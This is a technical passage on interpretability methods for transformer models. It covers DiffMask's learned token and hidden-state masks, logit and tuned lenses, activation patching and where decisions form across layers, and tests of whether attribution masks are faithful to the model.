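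This shortcut would not remove hindsight bias. Suppose a predictor copies erasure masks for the digit task, and the search picks one of the three 8s at random each time. The average label is 1/3 for each 8 and 0 for each 1. Averaging evens out the arbitrary choice among the 8s, but the 1s still get no credit because the search leaves them out every time. DiffMask avoids this particular problem by training on the model's output instead of on masks from a search.

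Two papers from 2026 support using one predictor to save computing time, though for other kinds of attribution. *GRAIL* (2026) explains decisions about time series such as heartbeats, and its predictor is about a thousand times faster than an exact method that takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. The predictor loses accuracy only on synthetic data with little signal. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an amortized model was more faithful than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than with 2,000 or 8,000.

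### Catching bad explanations

An explanation method can perform well on average and still make serious errors on single examples. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes a pizza review that a BERT model classified as negative. The amortized explanation missed the words "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than" instead. The paper's method is designed to detect such cases and use extra computation only on them.

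It estimates reliability in one of two ways. It can train several predictors from different random starts and measure how much their scores vary, or it can train another network to predict the explanation's error. If the estimate is poor, the method computes a slower explanation from random samples and mixes it with the amortized one:

$$\lambda\, \text{amortized} + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{sampled}.$$

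The method fits the weight $\lambda$ separately for each group of examples with similar uncertainty. Mixing worked better than switching to the sampled explanation. When the sampled explanations were worse than the amortized ones, switching increased the error, while mixing still reduced it.

The reliability estimates worked well on all four datasets. The table compares the mean squared error of all amortized explanations with the error of the half that the method rated most reliable.

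| Dataset | All explanations | Most reliable half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (popularity of articles) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

These experiments used only Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. More computation brings estimates of Shapley values closer to an agreed target, but learned masks have no such target. If per-example masks were used as the high-quality reference, the method would "correct" the predictor toward hindsight bias. Variation between predictors also may not reveal errors they all share, such as always dropping "five stars".

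Another way to decide when to trust an explanation is to learn to reject poor ones, as *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) does. With LIME explanations, the percentage of accepted explanations that were poor was on average 10% lower than with the best alternative.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the studied model's uncertainty, which is available before any explanation exists. They either explain uncertain predictions more thoroughly or skip them. If estimating the uncertainty takes $m$ model runs, an explanation takes $d$, and the user skips a fraction $\nu$ of the examples, the number of runs relative to explaining everything is $m/d + (1 - \nu)$. With 50 runs for the uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and 30% of examples skipped, this is 71%. Explanations were less stable and less faithful where the model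 was uncertain, mostly on small tabular datasets. But a mask predictor can also fail on an example that the model classifies with confidence, and this method would not detect that failure.

For masks, checking the divergence on each example is more direct and takes only one extra run. The examples that exceed the limit need to be fitted separately. The check cannot detect hindsight bias, because a mask that keeps only a single 8 passes it perfectly.

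### Which to choose

Per-example masks suit questions about sufficiency, such as whether a loan model would reject an applicant on the basis of the postcode alone. Hindsight bias is harmless here, because the question is only whether the kept parts are enough. Separate masks also make sense for a few hundred examples, or for inputs unlike any that a predictor could train on. A replacement vector that is fixed or learned on a larger dataset is safest, because it cannot be fitted to a single answer. For very short inputs, up to about 15 tokens, exact search is even better.

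A predictor is the better choice for thousands of examples, or for studying which parts a model still needs at a given layer. It should read one position at a time unless there is a reason to allow more. Its masks are easiest to interpret in early layers, before the hidden states contain the answer.

When there is enough compute to run both methods, the tokens that the predictor keeps and the search drops are worth examining. The model may have used these tokens without needing them, or the predictor may have kept them unnecessarily. Changing tokens instead of removing them can help distinguish the two cases. In the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1, changing the 3 to a 1 produces a tie between the 8s and the 1s and changes the output from yes to no. The model must therefore be taking the 1s into account, although erasure attributed nothing to them.

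## Reading masks layer by layer to see where a decision forms

A mask predictor that takes hidden states as input can output a different mask at every layer, so the masks show how a decision develops across layers. De Cao and colleagues built two versions of DiffMask, one that masks input tokens and one that masks the hidden states of a layer. Both produce a heatmap of tokens against layers, but a closed gate means something different in each, and the two often give different results for the same token.

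### What a closed gate means at a given layer

In the input version, a token's gate at layer $\ell$ is the product of its votes from layers 0 (the embeddings) to $\ell$. The studied model then runs again from layer 0. A closed gate at layer 5 therefore means that small networks can predict, from the model's hidden states at layers 0 to 5, that removing this token will leave the output largely unchanged.

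In the state version, the gate for the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from a single network $g^{(\ell)}$, and the model recomputes only the layers above:

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = g^{(\ell)}\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i^{(\ell)} = z_i^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)} + \big(1 - z_i^{(\ell)}\big)\, b^{(\ell)}.$$

There is no product here, so each layer's mask can be read separately. An open gate means that the layers above depend on something stored at that position. What is stored may have little to do with the original word there, because attention moves information between positions in every layer.

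A small example shows how far apart the two masks can be. BERT adds a marker called CLS at the start of every input and one called SEP at the end of each segment, and a BERT classifier computes its answer from the final state of CLS. Take a sentiment model with three layers and the input CLS, "superb", "acting" and a full stop. Suppose that layer 1 rates the sentiment of each word in context, layer 2 adds up the ratings at the CLS position, and layer 3 turns the total into the answer "positive". Assume also that the CLS position collects the ratings whatever vector it started with. The masks might then look like this, with the values for layers 0 to 3 in order:

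| Token | Votes | Input gates | State gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLS | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| superb | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| acting | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| full stop | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two versions agree at layer 0, where the hidden states are the input vectors. "Acting" is kept at first because the word might carry sentiment in some reviews, and it is dropped once layer 1 has classified it as neutral. Its later vote of 1 has no effect because the product is already zero. That vote is also nearly meaningless, since training doesn't correct a vote that changes neither the penalty nor the output.

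At layer 2, the input mask keeps "superb" and drops CLS, while the state mask does the reverse. Both are right because the model needs the word in its input, but by layer 2 the word's rating has moved to the CLS position.

### Sentiment in BERT-base

The real sentiment model shows the same reversal. DiffMask dropped 46.3% of the input tokens and 67.6% of the hidden states without lowering the classifier's score. In the input version, it dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation throughout the validation set and kept adjectives and nouns for more layers. It also dropped CLS and SEP, which were the most important positions in the state version.

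Part of this result follows from the model's design. The classifier reads only the last CLS state, so any correct method has to keep it. Whether a method does so is a useful sanity check. DiffMask gave that state the highest score in its layer for 99% of the validation sentences, compared with 71% for IBA.

The result for SEP is more informative because the classifier never reads SEP directly, so SEP's state can affect the answer only if other positions attend to it. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the separator to collect information from the sentence. In their example sentence, it does this as far as layer 12, and at the very top the mask can remove almost all the word states. They attribute the markers' low input scores to BERT's ability to infer the markers in later layers.

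That account is plausible, but the masks cannot confirm it. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing relevant to attend to must still attend to something, and SEP is present in every sentence. Replacing SEP's state could then disturb the model even if the state contained nothing about the sentence. Swapping the SEP states of a positive and a negative review would help decide between these explanations. The swap should shift the predictions if SEP collects sentiment, but change them very little if SEP only absorbs spare attention.

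### Question answering in BERT-large

The question-answering model has 24 layers, and DiffMask drops input words more slowly across them. On average, it dropped conjunctions at the embedding layer and prepositions at layer 1, but proper nouns only after layer 14. De Cao and colleagues point out that BERT learned to fill in missing words, so it can easily do without a preposition, whereas nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers in SQuAD. DiffMask also kept words in the question for more layers than words in the passage.

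Punctuation lasted longest, usually until after layer 17, and the separators also mattered as inputs. Neither was true for sentiment classification. This is probably because question answering depends on boundaries. SEP marks where the question ends and the passage begins, and punctuation separates a sentence about one team from a sentence about the other.

In the question about where the Broncos practiced, the passage also mentions that they stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The input masks dropped this wrong candidate only at layers 13 to 16. This is a single example, but the averages change at a similar depth. The masks can remove more than half of the hidden states after layer 9, and the number they can remove rises steeply at layers 13 and 14. De Cao and colleagues take this to mean that by then a few states contain enough information for the answer. Even when the masks in the higher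 layers removed over 95% of the input tokens, in nearly all cases the model gave its original answer more than 90% of the time.

DiffMask dropped fewer hidden states at layers 2 and 3 than at the embeddings and layer 1. De Cao and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that common words such as "the" gather information about their context as they pass through a transformer. A determiner can therefore be useless as an input even though its hidden state holds useful information two layers later. DiffMask kept the separator states in every layer except the last.

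When the model answered incorrectly, DiffMask's input masks still kept the true answer about 60% of the time, and the true answer's hidden states remained active in the top layers. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the true answer was still a candidate for the model. But true answers are mostly names and other nouns, which stay unmasked through more layers anyway, so the 60% should be compared with the rate for similar phrases in the passage that are not the answer.

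*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) supports their reading with a different method. Rana asked four language models 2,256 factual questions and averaged the hidden states for questions that received the same answer, calling each average that answer's centroid. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of the wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right option when the same question was multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the model's hidden state, compared with fourth to eighth closest for other errors. So a model's hidden state can be close to the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, at least for short factual questions.

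### Noise after one layer at a time

Jiang and colleagues repeated their word-removal test on 1,000 movie reviews from IMDB, adding IBA's noise after a different layer of BERT-base each time. The scores were best when the noise came after layer 1, 8 or 9.

Jiang and colleagues explain the layer 1 result by noting that the states have not mixed much yet, so each one still reflects the sentiment of its own word. They conclude that layers 8 and 9 encode a great deal of information about the prediction, because Xin and colleagues found in 2020 that stopping BERT at either layer gives results not much worse than running all 12.

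The match is encouraging, although the two experiments measure different things. Stopping early shows that the answer is already available at layer 8, while removing words shows that the state at each position still indicates how much that word matters. Both can be true while the model is still moving evidence from the words to CLS. Once the evidence is in CLS, a map of the states would highlight CLS instead of the words behind the decision. That would explain why the last three layers gave worse scores, and it fits DiffMask's finding that almost all word states can be removed at the very top of the model. The best layer for finding important words may therefore differ from the layer where the decision forms.

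### What a layer can be said to know

De Cao and colleagues write that BERT takes 13 to 16 layers to "realize" that the Marriott is irrelevant. The masks show only that a small network can predict the hotel's irrelevance from the states up to those layers, not that BERT uses this information to ignore the hotel. In the original run, the name stays in the input to the end, and only the small network discards it.

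The information may also become readable simply because the state is close to the model's output. BERT answers SQuAD questions by scoring every position as a possible start and end of the answer, so the later layers turn the state at "Marriott" into a low score for that word. A predictor that reads this state at layer 16 may be detecting an early version of that score. This would be good evidence that the model has nearly rejected "Marriott", but it would explain little about how the model does so.

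Because the votes are multiplied and each is at most 1, an input gate can never reopen. A model might set a candidate aside at layer 6 and return to it at layer 12 after linking two sentences, but the input masks could not show this.

Multiplication can also make a token's score fall from layer to layer when no layer holds more evidence against the token than any other. If each of the 25 networks for BERT-large gives a token a 98% chance of staying, independently of the others, its score is 0.98 at layer 0, 0.77 at layer 12 and 0.60 at layer 24. A slow decline is therefore weak evidence that a decision is forming. A sudden drop or a difference between two tokens at the same layer is better evidence. Training a separate predictor for each layer, without the product, would remove the built-in decline and let gates reopen.

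### Reading the prediction before the last layer

Masks show which tokens or states the output depends on, but they do not show what the model would answer at a given depth. The logit lens does this for language models. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and feeds it straight into the last step of the model, as if the layers in between did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U,$$

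where LayerNorm rescales the state and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the state it receives, so skipping the remaining layers amounts to replacing everything they would add with zero.

Zero is an arbitrary choice here for the same reason as in token masking, because the later layers may add something far from zero on average. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore learn a correction for each layer:

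$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, much as DiffMask's $b$ stands in for a missing token. The matrix $A_\ell$ accounts for differences in how layers represent the same information. Training brings the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output.

The correction makes a large difference for some models. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was so biased toward some tokens that its average output was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's. For comparison, the average outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. A late "decision" in a logit lens heatmap may therefore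 only show the layer where the lens starts to work.

Like DiffMask's predictor, a lens can read information that the model does not use. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the logit lens correlational for this reason.

To test their lens on this point, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden states that most affect the lens's output, erased each one from the model itself and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The same test would suit DiffMask. One could erase from the hotel's states whatever the predictor reads at layer 13 and see whether BERT starts to answer "Santa Clara Marriott".

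### One question, several methods

Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses a hidden state. It copies the state from one run of the model into another and looks for a change in the output. In DiffMask's terms, this closes one gate and uses the state from another input as the replacement vector. DiffMask instead searches for states that can be replaced without changing the output.

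Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, applied lenses and patching to the same prompts in Gemma-3-4B, a language model with 34 layers. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model must first infer Texas from Dallas, unless it has memorized the answer. Besides the logit lens, they used the Jacobian lens, which maps a state forward using the average effect of small changes at its layer on the output. For patching, they copied in states from the same question about Oakland. The lens results below are medians over 25 such questions about US cities.

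| Method | At the city's name | At the last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian lens | state readable from layer 7 | state readable from layer 23 |
| Logit lens | state readable from layer 22 | state readable from layer 25 |
| Copying one hidden state | changes the answer up to layer 24 | changes the answer from layer 25 |

Patching shows a transition between layers 24 and 25, where the information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland has reached the last token and the model's output no longer depends on it at the city's name. A lens alone would not have located this transition, because "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" long before it, and the layer where "Texas" first appears there differs by 15 between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens.

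DiffMask's state masks should show roughly the same handoff, with the gate at "Dallas" open through about layer 24 and closed afterward. At the last token, they would probably differ from the patching results. The state there may hold the request for a capital well before layer 25, but patching in the state from the Oakland run cannot show this, because both questions ask for a capital. DiffMask replaces the whole state with a learned vector, which would remove the request too, so the gate would have to stay open. The input masks would presumably keep "Dallas" at every layer, since the model cannot answer without it. None of these masks would show that the state at "Dallas" contains "Texas".

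To test whether the model uses "Texas", Zahedi and colleagues replaced only the part of a hidden state that encodes the state's name. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the city's name should produce "Sacramento", and such edits gave the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token, where "Texas" is also readable, such edits worked at most 8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city's name. The success there is strong evidence, but the failure at the last token is weaker evidence because an edit can also fail if it misses part of the information or comes after the model has started computing the capital.

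Lenses and patching also gave matching results in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the letters A to D rising to the top of the predictions in roughly the first half of the network, and the model choosing among them in the second half. The researchers then copied hidden states from a sentiment task into runs on multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter when the states came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later layers. The switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated. This confirms where the model settles on the kind of answer, but not where it chooses between A and B, because the copied states changed the whole task.

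Their sentiment task used the same dataset as DiffMask's. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer. The sentiment decision therefore also seems to form late in this model, although the model was given four examples in the prompt and wasn't trained specifically for the task.

### Where larger models settle an answer

Literature searches found no study that repeats DiffMask's layer-by-layer analysis on a large language model. The closest recent work, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns masks for models up to Llama-3.1-8B. But it learns one ranking of the model's parts for a whole task, so its masks do not show when a particular word becomes unnecessary for a particular answer. For larger models, the evidence on where decisions form comes mainly from lenses, patching and related methods.

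Rana's study reads hidden states and also intervenes on them. At each layer, it measures how often the state at the prompt's last position is closest to the centroid of the answer the model goes on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models have a similar one-layer jump between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. Before the jump, shifting the state of a wrongly answered question toward the right answer's centroid corrected at most 1% of errors. At 90% of the network's depth, it corrected 83% to 97%, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Rana notes that such late shifts may only write the answer into the state. Shifts of similar size fail before the jump and begin to work after it, which is better evidence that the jump matters, though at first they correct only 4% to 16% of errors.

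*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applies the logit lens to multiple-choice questions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It looks for the layer where the model's eventual answer rises most in the ranking of the options. For Qwen3-4B, this is layer 25 of 36. On one set of common-sense questions, the lens's accuracy was 26% before that layer and 87% from that layer on, and the 87% almost exactly matches the model's final accuracy.

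"Hard" is too strong a word for the other models. Every ranking that changes has a layer where it changes most, so finding that layer is not evidence of a sudden decision. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 24% to 63% at its decision layer and reached 80% only at the end. The study also has no causal test, so part of the jump may come from the logit lens becoming readable.

*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) does include such a test, for models that answer questions about images. Adding a third answer option made these models fail on questions they had answered correctly with two. Copying the last token's state from the successful run fully repaired the answers when the copy was made at about 60% of the network's depth or later.

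The table puts these results next to the older ones for BERT.

| Source | Model | Sign that the answer is settling | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Cao and colleagues | BERT-large | input masks drop a wrong candidate (one example) | 54–67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | BERT-base | best late layers for finding important words | 67–75% |
| Rana | four models, 1–9 billion parameters | the answer becomes readable | 47–71% |
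| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | four models, 2–8 billion parameters | the chosen option rises most | 56–80% |
| *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* | several image-and-text models | copied states repair the answer | about 60% |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | the last token takes over from the city's name | 74% |

DiffMask's results for BERT are loosely in line with what other methods find in newer models. All the estimates lie between 47% and 80% of the network's depth, but that range covers a third of the network, and each row measures something different. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rana finds the change at layer 15, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal find it at layer 18 using different questions and methods. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models decide earlier. Rana's results do not fit that pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B settles at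 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B at 62%.

Later layers can keep changing the hidden states after the answer is settled. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured how far each layer turns the hidden states and found only a few inputs whose states stop changing early. The later layers may be making the model more confident, preparing the next words or doing something unrelated to the answer.

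The depth also depends on which output one wants to explain. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, to choose products according to the hidden preferences of fictional characters, then asked it to state those preferences. In versions that described their own choices accurately, the newly trained parts that mattered most were at layer 38 for both tasks. In versions that chose well but described their choices badly, the parts that mattered most were at layer 49 for choosing and layer 38 for describing. One explanation is that layer 49 is too late for the model to put the preferences into words. Information can therefore drive one of a model's outputs and still be unavailable to another.

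A model that writes out its reasoning may form its decision after it has read the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B answer questions step by step and looked for its final answer in the hidden states before the first word of reasoning. Among the questions it answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the answer first somewhere in those states for 92% of simple factual questions and 43% of questions that combine two facts. They did not edit these states, so the results don't show whether the model used the early answers. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the lens ranked the correct answer first in only 5% of cases, less often than a plausible wrong answer. The model seems to solve these puzzles while writing, so masks over the layers of the prompt would miss the point where the decision forms.

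## Checking whether a mask reflects what the model does

The layer-by-layer results are informative only if the masks reflect the model's computation rather than quirks of the gates, the replacement vector or one training run. Checking this requires tests that involve the model itself, because agreement with human annotators doesn't show what the model computes. De Cao and colleagues want to use their method to detect a model's deficiencies, and they point out that those are usually cases where the model does not behave like a person. Researchers mainly use five tests, each of which can rule out a different kind of failure.

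### Does the output survive hard masking?

The most basic test sets every gate to exactly 0 or 1, runs the model on examples not used to train the gates, and compares the outputs with those of the unmasked model. De Cao and colleagues report that the BERT sentiment model's F1 score on the validation set was 37.9% without masks, 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked.

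These figures show that the masks leave enough for the model to do its task on new sentences. They are weaker evidence that the masks preserve individual decisions, because F1 measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the model's original predictions. If masking had changed no predictions, the score would have stayed at 37.9%. But if masking corrected the predictions for 60 of the 1,101 validation sentences and spoiled them for 49 others, accuracy would rise by only 1 point even though a tenth of the predictions had changed. The share of predictions that match the original ones is a better measure, which De Cao and colleagues report for question answering.

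The test also needs a control that closes the same number of gates at random. If the output usually stays the same with random closing too, the model needs little of its input and the choice of tokens means little. Even with this control, an unchanged output shows only that the kept parts are sufficient, so the test cannot detect hindsight bias.

### Do repeated runs agree?

De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask five times with different random seeds, which determine choices such as the starting weights. The scores, which range from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states.

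Both numbers are small, but if they are averages over all tokens, the runs could still disagree about the few tokens that matter. A gate that is open in two runs and closed in three has a standard deviation of 0.49. If a tenth of the tokens behaved like this and the rest never varied, the average would still be 0.05. Listing the tokens whose scores vary most is therefore worthwhile. They may be interchangeable, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review, in which case each run's mask is only one of several correct answers.

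Agreement between seeds shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of seed, but the result could still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the first word would give the same result with every seed. All five runs also used the same kind of mask predictor, so they would share any shortcut that this design favors.

### Does the mask depend on the model's weights?

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into two tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the top layer down or in one layer at a time. The other trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its saliency maps with those of the network trained on the correct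 labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided Grad-CAM was also the strongest alternative to IBA in the degradation test of Schulz and colleagues, which covers image tiles in an order set by each method's map. A method can therefore do well on that test even though its maps barely depend on what the network has learned.

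The outcome of a randomization test can depend on how one compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately once they took the signs into account. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a method that uses the weights can still fail because of the chosen task. Coarse maps also tend to look alike before and after randomization, as *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found for Grad-CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method, which is reasonable as long as someone looks into the reason for each failure.

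De Cao and colleagues do not include this test among their checks for DiffMask. It requires retraining the gates on the randomized model, since the old mask predictor would produce different masks simply because its input hidden states had changed. Even with retrained gates, the test is easy to pass. A random network may give nearly the same output for every sentence, so all the gates close and the new masks look nothing like the old ones. Training the model on shuffled labels gives a harder test, because a model that has memorized them still responds to its input. If the masks for such a model still favored "superb" and "awful", they would probably reflect the words more than the model.

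A related experiment suggests a real risk that a mask won't reflect what the model does. *Feature salience* (2026) put a watermark on images and trained classifiers in several settings. All the attribution methods it studied gave higher scores to the watermarked area, regardless of how the classifier was trained. One could test a text model the same way by planting a rare word unrelated to the label.

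### Deleting and inserting tokens

A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from a fully replaced input and puts the tokens back in the same order. Two common scores summarize these ideas for a set $S$ of kept tokens:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_S)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\bar S})_{\hat y},$$

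where $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $x_S$ keeps only the tokens in $S$, and $x_{\bar S}$ keeps only the others. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because its tokens alone preserve the confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the confidence collapses without them. Researchers usually average both scores over several sizes of $S$.

Comprehensiveness can catch a mask that leaves out duplicate evidence. If "superb" and "brilliant" are each enough for a positive prediction, a mask that keeps only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a poor score, because "brilliant" keeps the model just as confident after "superb" is removed.

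In the digit task, however, even the two scores together don't distinguish DiffMask's mask, which keeps all the 8s and 1s, from one that attributes nothing to the 1s. In the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1, a single 8 is enough for the answer "yes", and removing it produces a tie and changes the answer to "no". A mask that keeps only that 8 is therefore perfect on both scores, as is DiffMask's.

A sufficiency score is close to what DiffMask trains on, so a good result mainly confirms that training worked. Comprehensiveness is a more independent test, and so is either score when the masked parts are replaced with values that training did not use.

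Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used both scores to compare ways of finding masks for BERT. Each method was typically limited to 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. One method, gradient search, closely resembles learning a mask for each example. It adjusts a score for each token by gradient descent and samples on-off masks from these token scores. Random search tried many masks of the allowed size and kept the best.

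Random search beat gradient search on all five datasets, on both scores and for both ways of training BERT. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, random search scored 55.8 points for comprehensiveness and gradient search scored 30.0. Only a local search, which started from ten random masks and kept changes that improved the score, consistently beat random search.

Unlike DiffMask, gradient search has no learned replacement vector and sets a fixed maximum number of kept tokens, so the result does not directly apply to DiffMask. But it shows that using gradients doesn't guarantee a good mask. Anyone who fits masks to single examples should compare them with the best of many random masks found using the same amount of compute.

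### Tasks with a known answer

On real tasks nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers build small tasks where it is known. Only these tests have exposed hindsight bias directly, as in DiffMask's digit counting and GraphMask's colored edges. But the models are tiny, and a perfect score on hidden states of two numbers is little evidence of how well a method works on BERT, where every state mixes information from many words.

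The known answer must also describe the model, not just the data. Suppose one sensor measures the light of a lamp plus daylight, a second sensor measures only daylight, and a model has to tell whether the lamp is on. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is called a suppressor variable because it has no connection with the lamp by itself, but the model uses it every time. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and other popular methods for giving importance to such variables. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find which measurements are related to the lamp. If the goal is to explain how the model decides, the second sensor deserves credit, and a test with an answer key based only on the data would penalize a faithful method. De Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by inspecting the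 trained model's hidden states before they fixed the correct answer.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these tests run the model on masked inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data (the out-of-distribution problem). Earlier researchers objected that when performance drops on such inputs, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak, because replacing the tokens did cause the drop in the given trained model, and a model used to masked inputs would be a different model.

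Hase and colleagues argue that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But training doesn't teach the model how to respond to unfamiliar inputs, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token always produces the same input, which never occurred in that training. Suppose the model is 95% confident that "good" is positive. If it gives the mask token a 90% chance of being positive, "good" gets an importance of 0.05. With another random seed, the mask token might get 20%, and the importance of "good" would be 0.75, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

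The simplest remedy is a better replacement for the removed tokens. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, and compared accuracy under five kinds of removal. The two best methods were substituting the mask token and blocking attention to the removed positions. On sentiment classification with BERT, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Plausible words can introduce misleading evidence, so this result does not prove that they are less familiar to the model.

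A stronger remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every example to each batch, with the original label. If many reviews are reduced to "the" and half of them are positive, the model learns to give "positive" a probability of about 50% for that input. This training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removed tokens, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference. The comprehensiveness of masks from random search fell by up to 24 points, which suggests that part of the ordinary models' good scores came from erratic behavior on strange inputs. The method doubles the number of inputs per batch. More importantly, it produces a different model, so it can't be used to explain a model already in use.

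*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) makes the altered inputs more natural instead of changing the model. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the highest-scored tokens so that the sentence stays fluent but should get a different label. It starts with 10% of the tokens and goes up to 50%, and the best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest changes to flip the prediction. The table shows how many altered sentences were out of distribution for two versions of Gemma-2b, meaning that the model assigned them a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editors.

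| Replacement | Fine-tuned on the task, % | Instruction-tuned, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Attention to the token blocked | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Token deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Rewritten by an editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

For the general-purpose model, nearly all masked inputs are strange and most rewritten ones are not. The near-zero percentages for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. The percentages may therefore be low because the fine-tuned model can no longer detect odd text, not because masked sentences have become familiar to it.

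With the instruction-tuned model, the ranking of attribution methods was similar for all three editors but changed a lot between the other replacements. No method consistently beat a random choice of tokens on news topics. The editor needs its own training and many model runs, and it may flip the label by using a shortcut in the model instead of the highlighted evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested the editor only on classification.

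### Better scores for the same explanations

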